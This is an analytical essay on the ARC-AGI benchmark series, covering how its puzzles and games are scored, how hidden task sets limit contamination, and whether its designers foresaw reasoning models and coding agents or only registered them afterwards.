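# Do AI Benchmark Designers Foresee Breakthroughs, and What Happens to Scores Once Labs Target a Test?

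## What a benchmark score is and how the ARC-AGI tests work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks sample a skill with an obvious use, such as mathematics or repairing software. Designers of failure-based benchmarks instead build tests from tasks that current models get wrong, usually ones that people find easy. They hope that a rising score will then mark a real change in what AI can do. Some say that their results pointed to the change before it happened.

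The best-known tests of this sort are the three versions of ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, rather than how many it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series, runs yearly competitions on it and tests commercial models as they come out. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), four big labs, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they published with new models in 2025. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the first two versions with "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of AI reasoning, and of the coding tools that grew out of it, between late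 2024 and late 2025.

### From tasks to a score

Producing a score sounds simple: run the system on every task, mark the answers, report the share it got right. The marking rule matters more than one might expect, though. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 each answer is a grid of coloured cells, and it counts only if every cell is right. The system gets two attempts. An answer with 95 of its 100 cells correct earns nothing, though it would earn 95% under a rule that gave credit cell by cell. (Some teams do track that gentler number during development, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, because it gives them more to go on.)

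The number of tasks also affects how much luck can change a score. ARC Prize tests commercial models once on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so one lucky answer adds nearly a percentage point. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) advised against treating scores below 5% on that test as meaningful, because they attributed such scores to crude heuristics and chance fits.

A language model learns from an enormous body of text. If that text includes the test tasks, or close copies of them, a correct answer may be recall and doesn't show how the model would handle a new task. Researchers call this contamination. Designers try to prevent it by keeping the tasks used for scoring out of any material developers could train on.

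Scores from mid-2024 show how much difference this can make. When ARC Prize introduced a new hidden set for ARC-AGI-1, it ran several existing systems on both the published tasks and the hidden ones. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the published tasks and 17% on the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%, while a submission by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. These drops shouldn't be attributed entirely to exposure, because ARC Prize now describes the published ARC-AGI-1 tasks as the easier ones. But Greenblatt's submission faced the same difference in difficulty and its score didn't fall, so the 2020 winner's 22-point drop is probably due partly to tuning on tasks its developer could see.

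A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. ARC-AGI-1 has reached this point, with ten entries tied at 98.5% on ARC Prize's *Results* page as of 20 November 2026. The ten are not equally capable, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 35% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 100%. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2 still differ, but only range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

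### Base models, reasoning models, coding agents and harnesses

Four kinds of machinery come up again and again in arguments about these scores.

ARC Prize uses "base model" to mean a language model that answers in one go. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 without extended reasoning as examples. Elsewhere, the term often means a model that its makers have not yet fine-tuned.

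A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, checking them and sometimes starting over. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first prominent examples. Developers can usually set how long the model works, and the range is very wide. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning, used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

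A coding agent, such as the commercial products Claude Code and Codex, writes code, runs it and uses the results to correct it, repeating these steps until a software task is done. The approach also suits grid puzzles, because a program meant to capture the hidden rule is easy to check by running it on the examples and seeing whether it reproduces their outputs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Several agents write and test candidate programs in separate workspaces, and another component inspects the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard of the 2026 competition, running offline on four graphics processors.

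A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its prompts, its memory and any tools. Changing the harness can change a model's score a great deal. In late 2025 Poetiq built a harness that repeatedly refines a model's answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, at a particular cost per task. ARC Prize uses a minimal harness for its own tests of commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no code execution or web search.

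### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Every puzzle in the first two versions shows the solver typically two to five pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule has turned an input grid into an output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the output. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits rather than the coloured squares a person sees.

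ARC Prize gives an example small enough to work through in words. All the grids are two cells by two. In the first pair, the input has one blue cell at top left and three empty cells, and the output is entirely blue. In the second pair a yellow cell sits at bottom left, and the output is entirely yellow. The third pair is the same with pink. Now the test input has a single green cell, at bottom right. The answer is four green cells, because the rule is to find the one coloured cell and spread its colour over the whole grid. (The choice of colours is arbitrary, since the underlying file holds only numbers.)

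Even here, a solver can choose a rule that fits every example but fails on the test. In all three examples the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so the rule "fill the grid with whatever colour appears on the left" fits them all, but in the test the left-hand column is empty. Memorising the examples does not help either, because green appears in none of them. The solver has to work out the rule that a person would find natural.

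To make that demand fair, Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, notions that children typically pick up before the age of four. These include the ideas that objects persist and hold together, that small quantities can be counted and compared, that shapes can have symmetry, and that things can lie inside or outside other things. No puzzle needs language or facts about the world, and each follows its own rule, so practising on one should not reveal the answer to another.

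ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but makes the rules harder, partly because brute force could solve many of the puzzles in the first version. The best single entry to the 2020 competition solved only about 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations. The designers did not want to reward this, so the newer puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver must place objects one at a time because the position of each depends on the one before. Scores on the new version were much lower at first. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

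People also take longer on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, though they still solve the tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation reports an average human time of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The earlier paper by Chollet and colleagues gives a shorter average for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes, or roughly 160 seconds. By either figure, ARC-AGI-2 tasks require some deliberate thought, while ARC-AGI-1 tasks often needed hardly any.

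The human score on an ARC-AGI test depends on whether people are scored as a group or individually. The Foundation often says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two members of the public solved each task. The designers had removed the tasks that failed this bar, so the figure could not have been lower. About 75% of individual attempts at a task succeeded, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), an outside survey of work on the tests, gives 60% as the average test-taker's score. For ARC-AGI-1, the survey cites a New York University study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks. An AI score of 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore below the Foundation's 100% figure but above what most people would score on their own.

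ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Within eight months, the best AI score rose from under 1% to 100%.

### Who can see which tasks

Each version of ARC-AGI has several sets, and the Foundation guards some more closely than others. The numbers below are counts of puzzles for the first two versions and of games for the third.

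| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | none | Anyone |
| Public evaluation (a demonstration set in ARC-AGI-3) | 400 | 120 | 25 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | 55 | ARC Prize; the tasks also pass through the servers of companies whose models it tests |
| Private | 100 | 120 | 55 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners |

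Developers can use the public training tasks however they like. The public evaluation tasks let developers check their own progress, but only if they don't study those tasks or repeatedly adjust a system until it does well on them. Nobody can enforce this, so ARC Prize bases its official scores on hidden tasks.

The semi-private set exists because companies such as OpenAI and Google do not hand over their best models for others to run. Anyone who wants to test one has to send the tasks to the company's computers through its programming interface, and then no longer controls who has them. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any of the data. It concedes that some tasks may still leak over time, which is partly why it releases a new version of the test roughly every year.

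The private set is more secure. It is used to score entries in the ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants submit a complete program that runs without internet access, so the tasks are never sent to an outside company. This rule also excludes the strongest commercial models, so scores on the best-protected set come from a different and generally weaker group of systems than those that make headlines.

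Even a private set can leak information. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals almost nothing, but a team that keeps changing its program in response to its scores learns something about the hidden tasks without ever seeing them.

Disputes over these tests involve two questions. Chollet picked out a kind of puzzle that the language models of the following years kept failing and that reasoning models later solved. The first question is whether the test showed beforehand what sort of advance was coming or registered it only once it had arrived. The second is how targeting affects scores. Targeting means choosing training data, a harness or a version of a model to raise the score on a particular benchmark. Hidden tasks keep a developer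 from copying the answers, but the developer can still generate a million puzzles in the same format and train on those, and it is far from clear how much a high score means after that.

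## The case that tests built on known failures foresee breakthroughs

The argument behind ARC-AGI is older than GPT-3. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that AI researchers kept building systems that were very good at one thing, usually a board game or a video game, and then presenting the skill as a step towards general intelligence. He objected that developers can produce such skill by writing their own understanding of a task into the program, or by giving the program so much practice that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation.

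The extreme version of the practice route is a lookup table that records a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. The program copies the move from the recorded situation closest to the current one. With unlimited data it would play well but be useless for anything else. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of the time worked much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

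Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and can presumably learn other things. A machine's skill at chess doesn't support the same inference, because the machine may use a method that works only for chess.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it sees in training, into new skills. His formula averages over a chosen range of tasks. Leaving aside a weight for how much we value each task, a task contributes roughly

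skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He defines everything except skill by the length of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that does the task well enough. "Priors" are the share of that program that the system in effect contains before training. "Experience" is the relevant new information the system receives during training, as a share of the same program. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share still missing from the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly, taken together.

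An example on a number line shows why something would be missing at that point. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short rule that labels only numbers above zero "true" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is also "true", that rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet argues that the simplest account of past examples can discard the very information a learner needs for the next one.

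Some invented numbers show how the formula treats skill that developers build in. Two systems reach the same skill at a task. The first started with 0.2 of the solution, took in 0.3 during training and faced a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. The second started with 0.8 of the solution, built in by its developers. It took in only 0.1 during training, but its generalisation difficulty was also only 0.1, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. Building in the solution lowers the score because it raises the denominator and reduces the numerator.

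Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program. Chollet also admitted that his puzzles came with no measure of how much generalisation they required. The formula was more useful as a guide to designing a test. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, the designer should list the knowledge the tasks assume, and nobody should be able to generate practice material at will. The grid puzzles were Chollet's attempt at such a test.

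Efficiency in the formula means efficient use of information. The 2019 paper mentions money and computing time, which ARC Prize now reports beside its scores, only as possible additions. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC-AGI tests can differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, and took this as support for Chollet's framework. The finding shows that accuracy alone leaves out a lot, but a system can be cheap to run and still owe its skill to extensive training data or built-in knowledge.

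### From a failure to a missing mechanism

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the puzzles. By 2024 he and Knoop had turned this into an argument about language models in particular.

On their account, a language model stores an enormous number of small programs learned from its training text, and it responds to a prompt by applying the one that fits best. The model has the basic concepts of a small child, so missing knowledge can't explain why it fails a puzzle that requires only those concepts. It must lack a way to build a new program from old pieces when no stored program fits. Training a larger model on more text adds to the stored programs but doesn't give it this ability, so scores should barely rise. If scores barely rise for years and then jump, a new mechanism probably caused the jump.

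ARC Prize (2024) made the central prediction that June, when it announced its $1 million competition. It wrote that more scale would not enable language models to learn new skills, and that the field needed systems that "learn at test time", meaning that they adapt while working on a problem. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) described the competition as an experiment that offered the money to anyone who could prove the hypothesis wrong.

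This argument depends on having diagnosed the failure correctly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview from the same month, suggested a more mundane explanation: the models get a string of digits where a person sees a picture, and people would struggle with the digits too. Chollet replied that a language model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles handles small variations of them well. It can evidently read the grids and represent the rules, so the difficulty must be with unfamiliar rules.

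Better evidence comes from adding the supposedly missing mechanism to an ordinary model. Jack Cole, one of the competitors, had reached 35% with a model of 240 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. He had trained it on millions of artificial ARC-style puzzles, then fine-tuned it afresh for each test puzzle. According to Chollet, it would have scored 1% or 2% without that fine-tuning.

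Greenblatt's submission, which used GPT-4o, is an even cleaner comparison. Knoop and Chollet (2024) explain in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that Greenblatt had the model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, then ran them on the examples to find the ones that worked. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% with this search. The model was the same, so nearly all of the 38-point difference must come from the work done after the system received the puzzle. Brute-force search had already scored above 43%, but this result arguably supports the diagnosis better than o3's much higher score does, because OpenAI has never given outsiders a way to separate the effect of o3's reasoning from that of its training.

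### The scores from GPT-3 to o3

According to ARC Prize, scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed near zero through four years of scaling. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached only 18%. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of o3 at two settings that OpenAI had specified. These are the figures for the 100 semi-private tasks.

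| Setting | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Time per task | Estimated cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes | $26 | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 | 87.5% |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so even the lower setting cost several times as much as a person. The dollar figures are uncertain, though, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and ARC Prize has had to borrow prices from other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for running the lower setting on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize says it currently uses, the run would cost about $8,900. The higher setting used about 172 times as much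 computing as the lower one, and that ratio is more reliable than any of the prices.

That 172-fold increase added 11.8 points. The change from GPT-4o to o3 at its lower setting added 70.7, and ARC Prize argued that more computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to the same score. Greenblatt's 43% shows that search around an older model could achieve part of that gain. Achieving the rest that way was impractical, since Knoop estimated that beating the test would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested one without that training.

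Meanwhile, much cheaper systems were improving too. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. It credited the rise to language models that guided a search for programs, to fine-tuning on each test puzzle, and to combinations of the two. A large pool of the competition's low-cost entries could together solve 81% of the private tasks. So o3 was the most dramatic of several systems that got past the old limits by adapting to each puzzle. That fits the Foundation's diagnosis well, though it makes the o3 result look less like an isolated sign of a breakthrough.

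Base models have continued to score low. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) gave several models a single try at writing a program for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 8% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 20.75%, and letting models sample and refine many programs raised scores dramatically. The Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026. Scores did rise from 0% to around 20%, so "plateau" is a little too strong, even allowing for differences in how people ran these tests. But that rise took about five years, and reasoning models gained several times as much in a few months. This is probably the best-supported part of the case.

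### ARC-AGI-2 and coding agents

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly after o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) reported 24% for the winning competition entry, at $0.20 per task, and 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. Poetiq got the top verified score, 54%, with its harness around Gemini 3 Pro.

ARC Prize gave most of the credit to "refinement loops," its term for the cycle of trying, checking and revising that Poetiq's harness also runs. Two of the year's prizewinners used such loops, Jeremy Berman on solutions written in ordinary English and Eric Pang on Python programs. ARC Prize expected commercial developers to build similar loops into their systems soon.

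A coding agent works through the same cycle on software, which is why the Foundation links ARC-AGI-2 to coding tools. The Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Programming and the grid puzzles both meet these conditions, so it would make sense for a model that improves at one to improve at the other. The Foundation holds that the abilities ARC-AGI-2 measured are the ones that made Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

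Chollet's comments on o3 make the link more plausible. He thought o3 was searching through chains of thought, and that these amounted to programs written in natural language. He considered it a weakness that a computer can't run a chain of thought to see whether it works, so another model has to judge it. An agent that writes real code avoids this problem because it can run the code.

The dates match less closely. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a news digest, ARC-AGI-2 "saturated" when agentic coding abilities appeared in the models of November and December 2025, but the best verified score then was still 54%.

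### What the Foundation claims, and what it said beforehand

*ARC-AGI-3* has a section headed "Predictive power", but its wording is more careful than the heading. The Foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was, at the time, "the only benchmark to precisely identify the advent of frontier ...", and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 "corroborated" how good models had become at reasoning. A test can identify or corroborate an advance on the day a new model comes out, without having given any earlier sign of it.

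ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and says the earlier tests "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents". The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the claim under a subheading that said the tests had predicted the breakthroughs "before they happened".

Knoop's version, as TBPN Digest relays it, is easier to defend. He argues that ARC-AGI identifies gaps in capability before closing them becomes economically useful. The test then only has to precede commercial use, so a high score in December 2024 followed by a boom in coding tools during 2025 would count as a successful prediction, even though o3 already existed when ARC Prize tested it.

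There were also real predictions, which were most accurate about the kind of advance needed. In 2019, Chollet suggested that researchers treat the puzzles as program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program that fits some examples. The following year's winning entries did so. The June 2024 statement that systems would have to adapt at test time came three months before o1-preview and six months before the o3 result. On the day of the o3 result, ARC Prize said that o3 might score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute. The released version of o3 scored 3% at a medium setting, which was consistent with that prediction.

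The designers were much worse at predicting when the advance would come and who would make it. In June 2024 Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and Knoop expected the test to take years to solve. In October they wrote that o1 could not beat it, and Knoop predicted that an outsider would solve it, not "a commercial lab training massive models". In early December ARC Prize said the test had survived five months of competition, which it took as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI's score of 87.5% came out the same month, and ARC Prize called it surprising. In the designers' defence, the grand prize required an efficient, open-source system, and nobody won it in 2024 or 2025.

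Patel's interview with Chollet also shows that the prediction about test-time adaptation was less distinctive than it now looks. Patel told him that many scaling enthusiasts agreed that language models needed some form of deliberate reasoning on top, and expected it to be fairly easy to add within a couple of years. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part". Both sides expected roughly the right mechanism, but the enthusiasts were closer on when it would arrive.

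Chollet's hopes for what solving ARC-AGI-1 would mean have not held up very well. In 2019 he suggested that a system with human-level scores would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and listed as one of the test's weaknesses that nobody had established whether its scores predicted anything outside it. Systems now reach 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, above what most people would score. Even after the best models had done very well on the puzzles, the Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that they fell short of general intelligence, partly because they reason well only in fields their training covered.

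Some of the forecasts came so late that they were more about the spread of a technique than its discovery. The January 2025 revision of *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the Foundation's technical report on that year's competition, predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program synthesis and related kinds of test-time search within 12 to 24 months. This was a good prediction of how fast the idea would spread, but OpenAI had already announced o1 and o3. The claim about coding agents has even less evidence from before the event. ARC Prize's review of 2025 discusses refinement loops at length without mentioning coding agents, and the Foundation made the connection in 2026, when the tools already had a market.

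## The case that such tests only register breakthroughs after the fact

A sceptic can accept every score in ARC Prize's record and still deny that the tests predicted anything. On this view, AI improved, the scores rose, and the designers then said they had foreseen the improvement. Whether that is fair depends a lot on what "predicted" means, because people use the word for four different achievements.

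### Four meanings of "predicted"

The most demanding form of foresight is a dated forecast, in which someone writes down beforehand what will happen and by when. Judging one requires the original wording and an idea of what a forecaster with no theory would have said. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.43% for the model before it. Alberto Romero remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the line on the chart were extended, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. The test was saturated by then, and Romero's extrapolation did not require an account of what models lacked.

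ARC Prize's own numerical forecasts can be harder to check. When ARC Prize (2025) announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it estimated that o3 might score up to 15–20% with very high compute. The following month it tested the released o3 at its high setting. According to ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi*, the model answered only 15 of the 120 hidden tasks and got 6% of those right, or about one task. ARC Prize reasonably called the result unrepresentative, so the estimate was never properly tested.

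A forecast of the mechanism predicts what kind of change will raise scores, but not when. It can be tested only if it is narrow enough to rule out rival explanations and somebody later finds out how the successful system works. The June 2024 statement that systems would have to adapt at test time ruled out plain scaling but left room for nearly everything else, including fine-tuning on each puzzle, writing thousands of programs, or reasoning for longer. *ARC-AGI-3* dates chain-of-thought prompting, which improves answers by having a model write out its steps, to 2022, so part of the answer was already public when the statement was made.

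The day after the o3 result, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that outsiders did not know how o3 worked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputed Chollet's guess that o3 searched through chains of thought, and thought it might be a single language model producing a long answer. If Lambert was right, the broad forecast about test-time adaptation still holds, but Chollet's more specific idea of program search looks much weaker.

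"Predicted" can also mean that a test registered an advance when it arrived, sooner or more clearly than anything else did. ARC Prize made this claim in March 2025, when it called ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to pinpoint the exact moment" that AI moved beyond memorisation. Supporting the claim requires other tests' scores for the same models and a count of false alarms. The designer needs no foresight for this, and the test can be useful without giving any warning before the advance arrives.

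Finally, a test can help cause an advance by giving researchers a goal. ARC Prize says the best benchmarks "actively inspire research and guide innovation". Evidence for this would include researchers who changed what they worked on because of the test, and some reason to think they would otherwise have made the advance later. Offering a prize that leads somebody to make an advance is different from predicting it, though it may well be more valuable.

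The Foundation's phrase "predicted and tracked" doesn't distinguish an early signal from a forecast, so readers can easily mistake good evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

### Choosing tasks because models fail at them

AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, describes the design strategy as finding problems that people can solve but AI cannot. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed every older task that an entry to the 2020 competition had solved. They also studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new tasks around those failures. At launch, base models scored 0%.

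A score of zero can't fall, so if models improve for any reason, their scores on a test built this way will rise, and the rise will seem to confirm whatever the designers thought was missing.

Luck can even raise a score when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and a designer runs it once and keeps the 100 or so that it failed. The model starts with a score of zero on the new test, but it would get about half the tasks right on a second run. The real tests have this problem to a far smaller degree. The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so chance failures can't have been common among that test's tasks. The main worry is that any real improvement would look like support for one particular diagnosis.

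In March 2025 ARC Prize listed three weaknesses of reasoning models. The models struggled to treat symbols as having meaning, to apply several interacting rules at once, and to apply a rule differently depending on context. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen above 90%, but we can't tell from the overall score whether models gained three separate abilities, gained one, or just became more reliable at long chains of steps. A sharper diagnosis would have included a prediction of which kind of task models would solve first.

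High scores may not even show that models have the ability the designers had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) discusses a puzzle in which the solver removes the top and bottom objects. A person who can do that could likely do it again with objects of a different size, colour or number, but the paper considers it unclear whether reasoning models have this kind of competence. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the same doubt about ARC-AGI-1, asking whether a solver that has found a rule can apply it to closely related cases.

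Low scores can also be misread. GPT-5.6's poor showing on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of it to the test's software. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 completed all six with the settings on. The Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage without such help. That may be right, but someone who saw only the original score could easily have concluded that the model could not work out the game.

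The designers' best reply is that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed flat for years. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he can't have picked them to be hard for the models that later failed them. If the test only measured general progress, scores should have risen as language models improved greatly over the next four years.

A sceptic can answer that all-or-nothing marking hides progress, so steady improvement would look like years of near-zero scores followed by a breakthrough. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a puzzle takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. At 50% reliability per step, it solves about 0.1% of puzzles. At 70% it solves 3%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

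I think this weakens the argument from flat scores but doesn't defeat it, because Greenblatt's gain from adding search to an unchanged GPT-4o supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. The designers' reply also works for only one version of the test. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months of release, too soon to rule out ordinary progress.

### How much a jump should change our minds

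Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. To use invented numbers, suppose that before seeing a new model's score, we think there is a 25% chance that the model contains some fundamentally new mechanism. If it does, there is a 90% chance of a big jump on the test. We also need to know how often ordinary progress, such as better data or more training on similar puzzles, would produce the same jump.

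A 25% chance equals odds of 1 to 3. To update those odds after a jump, we multiply them by the chance of a jump with a new mechanism, divided by the chance of a jump without one. If a new mechanism would produce a jump 90% of the time and ordinary progress would produce one 20% of the time, we multiply by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance.

| Chance of the jump from ordinary progress | Odds multiplied by | Belief in a new mechanism, starting from 25% |
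|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 38% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 27% |

In the bottom row, the jump provides almost no evidence, however dramatic it looks, so the argument depends on which row applies. For o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the top row seems about right to me, or perhaps something even more favourable, given how little scaling had achieved. For ARC-AGI-2, I'd put the figure somewhere between the middle and bottom rows, because the designers had built the test around the failures of a kind of model that was only months old and improving quickly, and developers already knew the format.

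If the jumps were independent, two from the middle row would multiply the odds by 3.24 and raise the probability from 25% to 52%. But the same few companies produced the jumps on all three tests, often with successors of the same models. A single change, such as training models to reason at length, could account for more than one jump, in which case the second should count for much less than the first.

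Even the top row covers only what to believe once the score is known. To judge whether the designers foresaw the result, we have to look at how often they have been right.

### A short record, marked by its authors

The Foundation claims two successes, reasoning models and coding agents. Two is very few in a field where something important happens every year. A designer with no foresight could name a weakness of current models and wait. If there is a 70% chance each time that a celebrated advance could plausibly be described as fixing the weakness, the designer has a 49% chance of being right both times.

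The 70% is a made-up figure that represents how loosely we match advances to weaknesses. The looser the match, the weaker the evidence from each success. Here the designers themselves match the two after the event. In December 2024 ARC Prize called o3's result surprising. By March 2025 it was saying that the test had pinpointed the exact moment of the change, and by March 2026 that the tests had "predicted" it.

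This may be happening again with ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the organisers announced the year's results on 4 December, they pointed to recent mathematical proofs by AI, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. They said the proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

GPT-5.6 is a problem for this explanation. By the end of July it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. If both tasks require the same abilities, the test was slow to register them. Mathematics also meets the two conditions for automating a field that the Foundation had already given in *ARC-AGI-3*, enough knowledge and exactly checkable answers. If we accept that earlier explanation, we don't need the new one.

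The designers do publish their misses, and none of this means they are dishonest about their record. Before they launched ARC-AGI-3, they expected AI to need many more actions than people to work out a new game, even when it eventually won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong for the best models. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The forecast could fail because the designers had decided what to count before they saw the result. The claims about reasoning models and coding agents were never tested this way.

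### The dispute over successive versions

When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, Romero asked whether ARC-AGI-4 would push scores back to a fraction of a percent, and how many more versions there could be. The underlying objection is that if designers replace each beaten test, there is always an unbeaten one, so they can say that AI still lacks something important whatever happens to the scores.

The designers reply that this is the plan, and that they have never hidden it. In a January 2025 foreword published by ARC Prize (2025), Knoop and Chollet wrote that future versions would work on shrinking the gap between people and AI "towards zero". *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize has also said that it will end the series, and count general intelligence as achieved, once it can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to Chollet, the second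 version had been in the works since 2022, well before o3, so it did not begin as a response to defeat.

I find this a good answer to the charge of moving the goalposts. The series has a stated end point, and we would learn a lot if the designers tried hard to write a new test and failed. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the tests don't predict breakthroughs. Work on ARC-AGI-2 may have begun in 2022, but its final tasks drew on a study of reasoning models that did not exist then. And if the policy guarantees that there will always be another gap, finding one doesn't confirm any particular theory of what AI lacks.

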